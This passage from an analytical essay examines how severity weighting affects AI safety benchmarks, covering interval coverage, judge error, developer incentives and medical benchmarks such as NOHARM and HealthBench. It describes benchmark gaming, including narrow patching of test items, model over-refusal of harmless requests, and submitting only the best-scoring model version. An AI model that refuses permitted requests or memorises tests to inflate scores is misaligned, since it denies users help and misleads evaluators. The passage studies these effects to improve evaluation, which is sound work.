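The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the average of many independent results roughly following a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and it uses the observed failure rate in place of the unknown true one. Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100% and, for each, simulated 200 sets of results at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items.

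Safety benchmarks are a harder case than that average suggests because their failure rates are often close to zero. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a test of 100 items will show no failures 37% of the time. The observed rate and estimated standard error are then both 0, so the standard interval has no width. As a result, the standard interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals on a 20-question tool-use test, along with others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

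Both faults appear when comparing Models A and B in the worked example. Model A, which failed no heavy items, had a weighted score of 2.5%. Its standard interval runs from 1.8% to 3.2% because the calculation assumes that a model that passed all ten heavy items never fails one. Model B, which failed two heavy items, scored 10.6%, with an interval from −1.9% to 23%. Across repeated runs of the model that fails 5% of routine items and 10% of heavy ones, the standard interval contains the true score only about 65% of the time, because it misses whenever the model passes all ten heavy items.

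Better intervals are easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains all the true failure rates under which the observed result would not be surprising. For 0 failures in 10, it runs from 0% to 28%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats every failure rate as equally likely, then updates on the results, is almost the same here. Bowyer and colleagues found that both had close to the right coverage in small samples. These intervals are for a single failure rate, but an evaluator can get one for a weighted score by drawing plausible failure rates for the routine and heavy groups separately, combining them with the group weights, and repeating this many times. Model A's interval then runs from about 2.5% to 17%.

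The same method gives a probability of only about 82% that Model B's true weighted rate is higher than Model A's, even though Model B's weighted score is four times as high. The reversal in the worked example depends on two responses and could easily be chance.

Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed results, does not help, because any resample of ten passes is still ten passes. Based on extensive simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. In the same simulations, the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for comparing two models on the same items deteriorated above about 125 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten heavy items, which carry half of the score.

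### Grader error

All these calculations assume that someone has correctly decided whether each response is a failure. Most large benchmarks leave that decision to a language model, known as a judge, and judges disagree. Messing measured this disagreement on AILuminate, using 36 of its public demonstration prompts, responses from four models, and a panel of three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, and rerunning the same judge on the same response accounted for less than 0.5%.

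Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general. But when Messing removed any one of the three, judge-related sources still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, so the broad result does not depend on a single unusual judge. In this safety test and in a test of labelling political content, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small, so the true standard errors were roughly two to three times as large.

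Adding more items does not fix this. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, Messing checked how often intervals based on one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around that one judge's opinion.

A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts all the scores together, which matters for an absolute failure rate but not for a ranking. A judge who is lenient towards particular models is a problem for both. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of general chatbot quality and separated out this second effect. Its contribution to the variance is the system-by-judge variance divided by the number of judges, and the number of items does not appear. With a single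 judge, the reliability of a benchmark, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between systems, therefore has a ceiling:

maximum reliability = system variance ÷ (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

On MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included some weak and outdated ones, and 0.80 with six current ones. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 items to match the reliability of two judges with 30. The ceiling rose to 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately, but this introduced a new bias, since the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often. It is unclear how far these figures apply to safety tests, where the verdict is often yes or no.

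Asking the same judge again is nearly useless, because a judge that misreads a response tends to misread it the same way every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate each response ten times for correctness and found that the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Anand at first got 99.8% of the repeated judgments back as identical copies from a cache, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

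A judge's errors on severe items affect a severity-weighted score the most. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real failures on severe items and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. A true failure rate of 10% then appears as 13.5%, and the weighted score is about 1.8 points too high. With ten heavy items, this bias would go unnoticed next to a standard error of 4.8 points. With 582 severe items, the bias is more than twice the standard error of 0.8 points.

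Human grading can correct such a bias. Arawjo recommends a method called prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a small random sample of the responses. The method then adjusts the judge's average over the whole set by the average gap between the human grades and the judge's grades on that sample. High agreement between judge and human does not remove the need for this correction. In Arawjo's simulations, statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores could give false positives even when agreement was "almost perfect", and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest at that level.

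If a benchmark has few heavy items, experts could grade every response to them. Twenty models and ten heavy items produce 200 responses, which is a few days' work. With 582 severe items there would be 11,640 responses, so a designer who adds severe items to reduce the noise will probably have to use a language-model judge and correct its grades using a sample graded by experts.

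## Incentive theory: why developers would target heavy items

If customers or regulators care about a safety score, developers have a reason to fix the failures that lose them the most points. Those failures are easy to identify on a benchmark with a few heavy items. Economists worked out the basic theory of this problem decades before chatbot safety benchmarks existed, mostly to explain how employers should pay workers.

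### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. An employer wants a worker to do several tasks, but sees only noisy measures of the results and has to base pay on them. Their main example is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking, so critics of such schemes expected teachers to neglect whatever was not tested.

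Suppose pay rises by α_i for each unit of measured performance on task i, and let C be the cost to the worker of all the effort put in. If the worker does some of every task, effort on each one settles at the point where

α_i = ∂C/∂t_i

where t_i is the effort on task i. The left side is the reward for slightly more effort on the task, and the right side is what that effort costs. If all the tasks draw on the same limited time, an extra hour costs the same wherever it goes. The worker then puts every paid hour into the task with the highest reward per hour, and splits time between two tasks only if they pay equally well. A task that nobody measures gets only the effort that the worker would put in anyway.

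Rewarding the measured task can therefore do harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without an unmeasured task, the best contract has no performance pay. This result assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, which is plausible for teachers and more debatable for AI companies working on hazards that no benchmark covers. The conclusion weakens if work on one task helps with the other. Tools that a developer builds to find bad answers to ten weapons prompts may also find bad answers to others, in which case the model implies a stronger reward.

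### What fixing a heavy item is worth

The model applies to developers, even though nobody pays them per point, if a better score brings sales, prestige or easier approval roughly in proportion. Grades with cut-offs, like AILuminate's, don't reward developers proportionally, because a small improvement matters a lot near a cut-off and hardly at all elsewhere.

In the 1,000-item example, the model fails 10% of the ten heavy items and 5% of the 990 routine ones. Removing all failures on the heavy items improves the expected score by 5.0 points, while halving the failures on the routine items improves it by 1.2. With equal weights, the same improvements would be worth 0.1 and 2.5 points, so the weighting reverses which one raises the score more. Fixing one heavy item is worth 0.5 points on average, and fixing one routine item is worth 0.0025. A developer would therefore start with the heavy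 items unless they took more than 200 times as much effort to fix.

Developers might target heavy items. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of improving a small language model on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. A 10% improvement cost about $385 for questions near the cheap end of the range and $37,000 near the expensive end, almost a hundredfold difference. These estimates are for general training, which improves performance on many questions at once. Training on a particular test item would probably be far cheaper.

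Haupt and colleagues also adapt the multitask model to calculate the best weights for a benchmark. In the simplest case, where items are independent, their formula comes to

best weight = social value ÷ (1 + risk aversion × noise ÷ improvability)

The best weight for an item that is noisy or hard to improve is lower than its social value would suggest, because a risk-averse developer won't invest much in it. But high severity alone doesn't justify a lower weight. If a heavy item is 100 times as valuable as a routine one, and equally noisy and improvable, the best ratio is still 100 to 1. In the example, a heavy item's result has about 1.9 times the variance of a routine one's, which could lower the best ratio, but no further than about 53 to 1.

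The formula counts better performance on the items themselves as the social benefit, which is a serious limitation for safety benchmarks. It treats training a model on the ten test prompts as just as useful to society as making the model safe. The formula therefore can't determine how heavy weights should be when developers can cheat in this way.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment between categories to win head-to-head comparisons. In one numerical example, the categories have weights of 35% and 65%, and two developers with very different strengths both end up about 14 times as capable in the heavier category as in the lighter one. Even a moderate difference in weight can therefore have a large effect.

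However, the reward for improving also depends on how close the rivals are. On the usual curve for win probabilities, a developer that wins 90% of comparisons in a category gains only about a third as much from a small improvement as one that wins half of them. A developer that loses 90% gains equally little, so one far behind on weapons items might rationally work on something else. Raman and colleagues found that developers on Chatbot Arena improved more in the categories where they lagged, which suggests that giving up is uncommon, at least for general abilities.

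### Four responses to heavy items

A developer that wants a better result on the heavy items can respond in four ways.

| Response | Effect on the weighted score | Effect on the hazard | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction of the hazard | Up to 5.0 points better | Falls | The improvement holds on unseen items |
| Narrow patching | Up to 5.0 points better | Hardly changes | Unseen items from the same hazard class |
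| Over-refusal | Up to 5.0 points better | Falls, along with usefulness | Harmless requests on the same topics |
| Selective submission, best of ten versions | About 5.3 points better | Does not change | A retest on fresh items |

Narrow patching means fixing the model's behaviour on the tested items without reducing the hazard they represent, for instance by training it to refuse those ten prompts and close variants of them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a case of the same problem in schools, where a South Carolina geography teacher was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

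Heavy weights make patching less costly and harder to detect. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, includes a simple model of developers who may train on benchmark data. A developer's benefit grows with how much more of this data it uses than its rivals do. Developers weigh that benefit against a fixed cost, a cost that grows with the amount of data, and a penalty if they are caught, which becomes more likely the more they use. On an equally weighted benchmark, a large gain requires training on a lot of test data, but in the 1,000-item example, training on ten prompts, or 1% of the test, could remove two thirds of the expected failure score.

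*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares the datasets in a benchmark to voters and examines how many of them a developer would have to "bribe", by training on them, to put its model first. An item with 100 times the normal weight is like a voter with 100 votes. Finding the smallest set of bribes is computationally intractable in the worst case, but this offers little protection in practice because the same analysis calculates the exact number for any particular benchmark. When ten items carry half of the weight, it is also obvious which items to target first.

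Over-refusal means declining harmless requests to avoid failing dangerous ones. A model that refuses every question mentioning pathogens or explosives will pass most heavy items, and if the benchmark contains only dangerous requests, it loses nothing because helpfulness isn't measured. Designers can measure helpfulness by adding harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a student's question about how vaccines are made, but these need enough weight to offset the gain from refusing. In the example, refusing everything on the heavy topics removes 100 units of expected weighted failure. Refusing fifty harmless look-alikes with a weight of 1 each would add back only 50 units, so over-refusal would still improve the score. Commercial pressure also limits over-refusal, because users notice when a chatbot refuses ordinary questions, whereas few would notice a patch.

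### When targeting is what the designer wants

Developers who concentrate on severe hazards are doing what the weights are meant to encourage. Whether this makes the model safer depends mostly on how the designer chose the items.

If the designer draws the heavy items at random from thousands of possible weapons requests and keeps them secret, the developer can't patch them individually. Apart from over-refusal and luck, it can improve its score on them only by reducing failures across the whole class. The developer might neglect routine hazards as a result, but that can be the right choice. If heavy failures disappeared while routine failures doubled from 5% to 10%, the overall score would improve by 2.5 points, and if the weights are accurate, expected harm would fall too.

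If a benchmark has ten known severe items that never change, a developer can gain the same 5.0 points by patching those items as by removing the hazard. Adding severe items weakens the incentive to patch, even if the items are public. If 582 severe items share half of the weight, removing the whole hazard is still worth 5.0 points, but fixing any one item is worth less than 0.01. Suppose a real reduction in the hazard costs $100,000 and a patch costs $1,000 per item. Patching every item would cost $10,000 with ten items and $582,000 with 582.

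These figures are invented, and the comparison assumes that every patch takes separate work. A single training run can cover hundreds of prompts, in which case patching still takes little work. But training on hundreds of varied requests is also more likely to improve behaviour on untested ones, which narrows the difference between a patch and a real reduction. How well such training generalises has to be measured and can't be derived from these incentive models.

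### How variance rewards repeated testing

A developer usually has many versions of a model, from different stages or settings of training. Selective submission means testing many of them and publishing only the best score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally safe versions. If the errors in their scores are independent and roughly normal, the best-scoring version will on average look about 1.5 standard errors safer than it is. That is 7.4 points in the weighted example and 1.1 points under equal weights.

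The figure of 7.4 is too high for this benchmark because its scores cluster instead of following a bell curve. Luck on the heavy items can remove only the 5.0 points they contribute on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten versions passes every heavy item. The exact probabilities give a gain of about 5.3 points, with the extra 0.3 coming from luck on the routine items. Testing ten versions therefore improves the score slightly more than eliminating the hazard would.

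Real improvements raise the measured score much less reliably. Cutting the failure rate on heavy items from 10% to 5% raises the expected score by 2.5 points. But if a developer tests the old and new versions once each, the new one will have fewer heavy failures only about 48% of the time, and more about 18% of the time.

Versions of the same model share many weaknesses, which reduces the gain from selecting the best one. If errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 between versions halves the gain. Testing more versions adds little. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for exam-style AI tests, mentions developers trying up to 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena. Testing that many would raise the expected gain from 1.5 to only 2.0 standard errors.

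In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for rankings based on votes. Submitting identical copies of a model benefits the developer when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, because each copy gets its own random draw of votes. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. In simulations based on Chatbot Arena data, an extra copy raised some models by around eight places on specialised leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. The proof assumes that developers care about their best model's position, not the average of all their models. That seems realistic for companies that advertise a top ranking, but a regulator might care about every version on sale.

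Hays and colleagues point out that developers cannot benefit from lucky results in private testing if the public score comes only from retesting on fresh data. On a safety benchmark, fresh data has to mean new heavy items as well as new runs, because a version that always passes the ten original items will pass them again. Evaluators can also ask developers to rank their own versions, then cap each version's score at the lowest score of any version ranked above it. A lucky copy then helps only if the copies ranked above it are lucky too, and in the simulations the gain from copying almost disappeared.

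Reducing noise in the scores also limits gaming. Messing estimates that a scoring process that averages out variation from sources such as judges and prompt wording would narrow the range for gaming by about 43%. With 582 severe items instead of ten, the expected gain from testing ten versions falls to 1.3 points.

### The argument over hidden or random weights

If developers target heavy items because they know the weights, a designer could hide the weights or choose them at random. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), Ederer, Holden and Meyer trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not predict which part the exam would cover.

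In Ederer and colleagues' own model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. Under published pay rates, the worker concentrates on the easier task. No choice of simple contracts will always get the worker to do both tasks, whichever one is easier, but random rates can. The employer commits to a coin toss that decides which task will earn the higher rate, and a worker who dislikes risk spreads effort across both as insurance.

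For example, suppose one task is 1.5 times as hard as the other and the coin toss decides which one is paid. With a pay rate of 1 and a risk-aversion coefficient of 4, a value Ederer and colleagues use in their calculations, the worker puts about 65% of effort into the easier task by their formulas. With equal published rates, the share would be 100%.

Workers who dislike risk also want to be paid for bearing it, so random rates cost the employer more. Ederer and colleagues prove that published rates are better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker is not risk-averse enough, or if the employer does not care enough about balance between the tasks. AI developers probably know better than benchmark designers which hazards are easy to fix, and designers want progress on more than one hazard. Risk aversion is harder to judge. A large company with many products may care only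 about its average result, so a weight equally likely to be 50 or 150 would have the same effect on it as a weight of 100. A company that needs a good score to launch its main product would be much more cautious.

Random weights balance effort between tasks, but they don't make that effort more genuine. Even a cautious developer could respond by patching all the known items. Hiding the weights may also achieve little, since any developer can guess that a nerve-agent prompt counts for more than a request for song lyrics.

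Random severity weights also make the score harder to interpret. If a coin toss gives severe hazards either 25% or 75% of the weight, a model that fails half of the severe items and 5% of the routine ones scores either 16% or 39%. Models scored under the same draw can still be compared, but a change from one year to the next might reflect only the coin toss, and the weights would no longer be based on a judgment about harm.

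The strongest objections to secrecy are practical. Reducing a severe hazard can take months, and a developer that doesn't know what will count may put the work off or do whatever is easiest. Outsiders cannot check a hidden formula for mistakes or favouritism. Favouritism is a realistic concern when evaluators depend on developers for money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares this risk to the position of credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and both sides kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. In a case like this, the developer with the most to gain may have access to a test that is hidden from everyone else.

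A designer can publish the weights and still get most of the benefit of secrecy by hiding the items. Developers would then know that weapons requests make up half of the score, and could plan for that, without knowing which requests will appear. *LLM Olympiad* proposes a similar procedure for tests in general, in which organisers seal the tasks in advance and developers submit a final version of their model before seeing them. If the organisers publish the items after scoring and write new ones for the next round, outsiders can check the results. However, every round then needs new severe items, which take the most expertise to write and are the most dangerous to publish.

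## AI benchmarks re-scored under different severity weights

Re-scoring means recalculating scores from the models' existing responses with different weights. The models don't have to be run again, and any change in the ranking must come from the weights. Re-scoring therefore directly tests how much a result depends on a value judgment, though it can't show which judgment is right.

Few benchmarks can be re-scored under different severity weights, because most don't grade severity. The best material comes from medicine, where doctors already had scales for rating harm to patients.

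### How NOHARM scores a case

*First, do NOHARM* has the most fully documented weighting. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, where primary care doctors write to specialists for advice about a patient. The developers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take across them, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale, where 1 means taking the action could do severe harm and 9 means leaving it out could. An AI system can therefore fail by recommending something harmful or by omitting something the patient needs.

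In the December 2025 version, a mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25. The harm in any one case cannot exceed that of a single severe error:

harm = the smaller of 25 and (mild errors + 5 × moderate errors + 25 × severe errors)

case safety = 1 − harm ÷ 25

The benchmark's safety score is the average over all the cases. Here is how the formula works on two invented cases.

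| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild errors | 2 | 4 |
| Moderate errors | 3 | 2 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 2 + 15 + 25 = 42 | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Harm after the cap | 25 | 14 |
| Case safety | 0% | 44% |

The average is 22%. Without the cap, Case A would score −68% and pull the average down to −12%.

Raising the weight of a severe error also raises the cap. With a weight of 100, Case A still scores 0%, but Case B rises from 44% to 86% with the same errors, so an absolute score means little without the weights. As the weight rises further, the score of every case without a severe error approaches 100%, and the safety score approaches the share of such cases.

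This gives the capped score an advantage over the 1,000-item example, in which heavier weights reduced the effective sample size from 1,000 to 12. Each of NOHARM's 100 cases counts for at most 1% of the score, however heavily severe errors are weighted. A system that made severe errors in 20% of cases, and no other errors, would score 80% with a standard error of 4 points, the same as on an ordinary pass/fail test of 100 items. The capped score has this advantage partly because severe harm is possible in many of the cases. In about 29 of the 100, doing nothing could severely harm the patient.

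The cap itself improves precision only modestly. Suppose 15 of those 20 cases have one severe error each and the other five have three. The cap then lowers the average harm from 30% to 20% and its standard error from 7.1 to 4.0 percentage points. As a share of average harm, the standard error falls only from 24% to 20%.

The tradeoff is that a case with three severe errors gets the same capped score as a case with one. A system loses 10 points for thirty severe errors if they fall in ten cases, and 30 points if they fall in thirty. A developer also gains no points by fixing two of the three severe errors in a case, even if a real patient would be much better off.

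### Counting errors or counting cases

A benchmark that penalises harmful advice might reward a system for giving no advice. To check this, NOHARM scored an imaginary "No Intervention" model, which reassures every patient and recommends no tests or treatment. It made 29 severe errors in 100 cases. The worst real models made about 40, so by this measure doing nothing was safer than using some of the models.

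The No Intervention model, which does nothing, had a severe error in about 29% of cases (one in every 3.5), more than any language model. The worst language models must therefore have made several severe errors in the same case. The paper concludes that No Intervention produced more potential harm than every language model tested, but this holds only when counting the cases with a severe error.

Both counts use the same responses and the same definition of severe, but they give different results on whether some models are worse than nothing. Counting cases makes sense if a single severe error ruins the patient's outcome, while counting errors makes more sense if each one adds separate harm, as a missed infection and a missed fracture would.

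The weight given to omissions matters even more. In the 2026 version, omissions account for over 80% of all severe errors. If they had no weight, the No Intervention model would lose almost no points, and most of the other systems' severe errors would not count either. A benchmark that tests only whether a model refuses dangerous requests gives omissions zero weight, so a model can score higher by over-refusing.

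More restraint can make a system safer or more dangerous. The December version measured restraint as the share of a system's recommendations that were clearly appropriate rather than debatable. Systems with intermediate restraint were the safest. GPT-5 was already restrained, and prompting it to hold back less improved its safety score. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. A single penalty for bad recommendations would have pushed both models towards more restraint.

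### Agreeing that an error is severe

A severe error in the December version has 25 times the weight of a mild one. The developers count an error as severe only if all three physicians rate its potential harm as severe. If two rate it as severe and the third as moderate, the error counts as moderate and loses four fifths of its weight.

Agreement among raters to within two points is good enough for deciding whether an action is appropriate, but heavy weights depend on differences of a single point. On appropriate and inappropriate options, 95.5% of the ratings fell within two points of each other, and 84% were in what the paper calls near-perfect agreement. Ratings of 9, 9 and 8 count as near-perfect agreement but lower the weight from 25 to 5, and ratings of 9, 8 and 7 count as agreement but lower it from 25 to 1.

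Requiring unanimity can still be the right choice when severe errors are rare. Suppose each physician independently recognises 90% of truly severe options and wrongly calls 10% of moderate ones severe. Among 100 severe and 1,000 moderate options, the two possible rules would give these results:

| | Truly severe options labelled severe | Moderate options labelled severe |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73 | 1 |
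| At least two agree | 97 | 28 |

The majority rule finds more of the severe options, but more than a fifth of its severe labels are wrong. Unanimity misses about a quarter of the severe options but almost never wrongly labels an option severe. With a weight of 25, either kind of mistake changes the score substantially, and which rule distorts it less depends on the ratio of moderate to severe options. Physicians share training and habits, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which would narrow the gap between the two rules.

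A recommendation outside the list of options has no weight. The developers built the list by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations and merging duplicates among the 17,278 suggestions. The list captures the mistakes that language models commonly make. A strange and dangerous recommendation that none of the eight suggested would not affect the score, although a safety benchmark is supposed to catch such rare failures.

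### Whether the ranking survives other weights

NOHARM tested its severity weights by re-scoring the models on a grid of alternatives. One side of the grid sets how many mild errors equal a moderate one, and the other sets how many moderate errors equal a severe one. NOHARM uses 5 for both, which gives weights of 1, 5 and 25. At every point on the grid, it compared the five safest models with the five safest at the neighbouring points, where one of the two multipliers is higher or lower by one. It measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of models on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ by one model score 0.67, because four models are on both lists and six are on at least one.

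The developers report that weights close to theirs give similar results, so weights of 1, 6 and 30 would probably leave the leading group unchanged. The test is much less informative about equal weights or a severe weight of 1,000, because small changes at each step across the grid could add up to a large one.

When the multiplier rises in steps of one, we should also expect rankings to look more stable at higher multipliers, whatever the models are like, because each step is a smaller proportional change. Going from 1 to 2 doubles the multiplier, while going from 5 to 6 raises it by only a fifth. Multiplying the weights by a constant factor at each step would be a fairer test, as would comparing the chosen weights directly with much higher or lower ones.

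The test looks only at the top five models, so it misses changes further down the ranking, although a hospital might well want to know whether the model it already uses comes tenth or twentieth. This limit also avoids exaggerating changes of order within the top five. In this version, those models had statistically indistinguishable rates of cases with severe errors, so such changes would have meant little.

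For the 2026 version, the developers compared complete rankings instead. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. The new weights of 1, 8 and 24 were the lowest whose ranking reached a tau of 0.95 when compared with the rankings from neighbouring weights. At 0.95, about one pair of models in 40 switches order.

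Both versions passed a stability test, but their weights reflect different judgments about severity. A severe error counted as much as five moderate errors in 2025 and counts as much as three in 2026. Suppose one system makes a single severe error and another makes four moderate ones. Their weighted error totals are 25 and 20 under the 2025 weights, so the first system looks worse, but 24 and 32 under the 2026 weights, so the second does. A ranking can be stable around both sets of weights if the models being compared seldom differ in this way.

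### The severity-weighted F1 score

The 2026 version has 1,100 tasks, made up of the 100 original cases and 1,000 variants in which physicians changed details that shouldn't affect the advice. Its main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, up from about 29% in the earlier version, so rates from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

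Variants of a case tend to get the same result, as reworded requests do. If results for the 11 versions of each case had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,100 tasks would provide about as much information as 183 independent ones. The developers allow for this by resampling related tasks together when they calculate confidence intervals.

The main measure also changed. The December version combined the capped safety score with scores for completeness and restraint. The new version uses the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate) and recall (the share of appropriate actions that it recommends).

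F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Severity-weighted F1 gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. Suppose a patient needs eight actions: one whose omission could do severe harm (weight 24), two whose omission could do moderate harm (weight 8 each), and five minor ones (weight 1 each), for a total weight of 45. A system recommends everything except the most important action and adds one mildly harmful suggestion (weight 1). Its unweighted precision and recall are both 7 ÷ 8, so its F1 is 87.5%. With weights, its recall falls to 21 ÷ 45, or 47%, its precision rises to 21 ÷ 22, or 95%, and its F1 falls to 63%.

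Under the capped formula, the same case would score 0% because it contains a severe error. The F1 score still gives the system credit for the rest of its advice, so it measures overall quality better but is worse at flagging severe errors. The NOHARM paper compares the F1 score to the harm-weighted composite that an American health agency uses for hospital complications. The paper also reports the share of cases with a severe error, which is more useful to readers mainly concerned with severe harm.

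*Independent benchmark* (2026), a press release from AMBOSS, reports that the company's clinical tool came first with an F1 score of 86.15%. The tool also had the lowest rate of severe-harm potential of any system, at 2.9% of cases. However, the four clinical tools' error rates showed no statistically significant differences, so their ranking is of little help to a hospital choosing among them. The clinical tools' lead over the best general-purpose models is more reliable, because it held whether or not prompts asked for complete recommendations.

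The new version also includes a small experiment on narrow patching. The benchmark's developers, who keep some of its cases secret, trained one model on the public cases and gave another the public cases to read. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the secret ones. For models that received neither treatment, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.95. A secret set can therefore expose crude memorisation, even when its cases are very similar to the public ones. A model developer who trained on thousands of newly written consultations would be harder to catch, and might also have made the model safer.

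### Points within a conversation

OpenAI's HealthBench instead uses separate weights for each conversation. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave every criterion between −10 and 10 points. A response's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible.

In an invented conversation about chest pain, telling the user to call an ambulance earns 10 points, asking how long the pain has lasted earns 4, explaining the possible causes earns 3, and advising the user to wait until morning loses 9. The maximum is 17. A response that only says to call an ambulance scores 10 ÷ 17, or 59%. A response that asks how long the pain has lasted and explains the possible causes, but also advises waiting, scores −2 ÷ 17, or −12%. If each criterion had added or subtracted one point, the two responses would have scored the same.

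HealthBench's weights work well for setting which parts of an answer matter most, but dividing by each conversation's maximum score removes differences in severity between conversations. Perfect answers about sunburn and stroke both score 100%, and the benchmark averages them with equal weight. NOHARM's capped score, by contrast, divides every case by the same 25, so a case in which only mild errors are possible can't lose many points.

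HealthBench also has a measure called worst-at-k, which takes the lowest score among k answers to the same conversation and averages it over all the conversations. Suppose Model A scores 80% on nine answers out of ten and 0% on the tenth, while Model B always scores 60%. Model A has the better average, at 72%. But the chance that all k of its answers are good is 0.9 to the power of k, which gives these scores:

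| Number of answers (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |

The two models swap ranks at k = 3. Increasing k therefore works much like increasing the weight of bad answers, but it doesn't require a number for how bad they are. The choice of k is still a judgment about what matters. A value of 16 suits someone who cares about what happens when many people ask the same question, but it is a harsh measure of what a single user should expect. Sixteen samples would also almost certainly miss a weakness that shows up once in 10,000 answers.

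### Weighting datasets by their size

Weights can be chosen for precision as well as stability. A benchmark made up of several datasets can weight them equally or by number of items, and weighting by number of items nearly always gives narrower error bars. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) assessed 39 language models for use in German public administration on ten German-language datasets. Its performance tests cover summarising, question answering and identifying a text's topics, and separate criteria cover matters such as hallucination, energy use and political values. The top performers differed between tasks, so the weights can change which model ranks first overall.

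Weighting datasets by size can make a combined score more precise. Suppose a question-answering score combines a dataset of 1,000 items with one of 100, and a model answers 80% of each correctly. If the two datasets have equal weight, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, nearly all of it from the small dataset. With weights proportional to size, it is 1.2 points. The confidence interval is then about 43% narrower, so the benchmark can distinguish models whose scores were previously too close to separate.

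But the large dataset now determines 91% of the score. If it contains general questions and the small one contains questions about German administrative law, the more precise score is a poor measure of performance on administrative law. Dalerci and colleagues stress that a benchmark for choosing public-sector models has to reflect what the public sector needs, and the size of a dataset usually depends on how easy it was to collect. This is a good reason to keep equal weights and accept the wider intervals, or to enlarge the small dataset.

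Severe items are scarce on safety benchmarks, so weighting by size there would give the least influence to the hazards that matter most.

### Equal error rates with different severities

Severity weights change models' scores, but they can change the ranking only if models with the same error rate differ in their mix of mild and severe errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models differ in this way on factual errors. The study gave 21 downloadable models 10,000 questions in fields such as law, biology and finance. Other language models then rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) in half-point steps.

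Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula from earthquake research, in which N is the number of errors of at least severity m:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

The slope b describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get worse. If b is 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times as rare. If b is 0.6, each point makes them only about four times as rare, so severe errors make up more of the total.

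Among the 210 possible pairs of models, 31 had error rates within five percentage points of each other and slopes whose confidence intervals didn't overlap. The paper leads with a higher count of 85, based on what it calls human-consensus scores. The human study it describes covered 519 answers from 15 models, or about 35 per model, which is enough to check the judges but not to estimate a slope for each of 21 models. The lower count is safer to rely on, but it ranges from 7 to 58 depending on how the two judges' ratings are combined.

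The slope is also a poor guide to how many severe errors a model makes. The paper's clearest example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which have almost the same error rate but very different slopes. However, the fitting procedure set a separate starting point for each model. It used errors from 0.5 upwards for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 2.5 upwards for Ministral-14B, so the two slopes cover different parts of the scale. When all models share the same starting point, the number of distinguishable pairs is 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5, and only 2 at 3.0.

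Counting the severe errors gives a clearer answer. The paper reports how many errors each of two models made at a severity of 3.0 or more, so we can compare those two directly.

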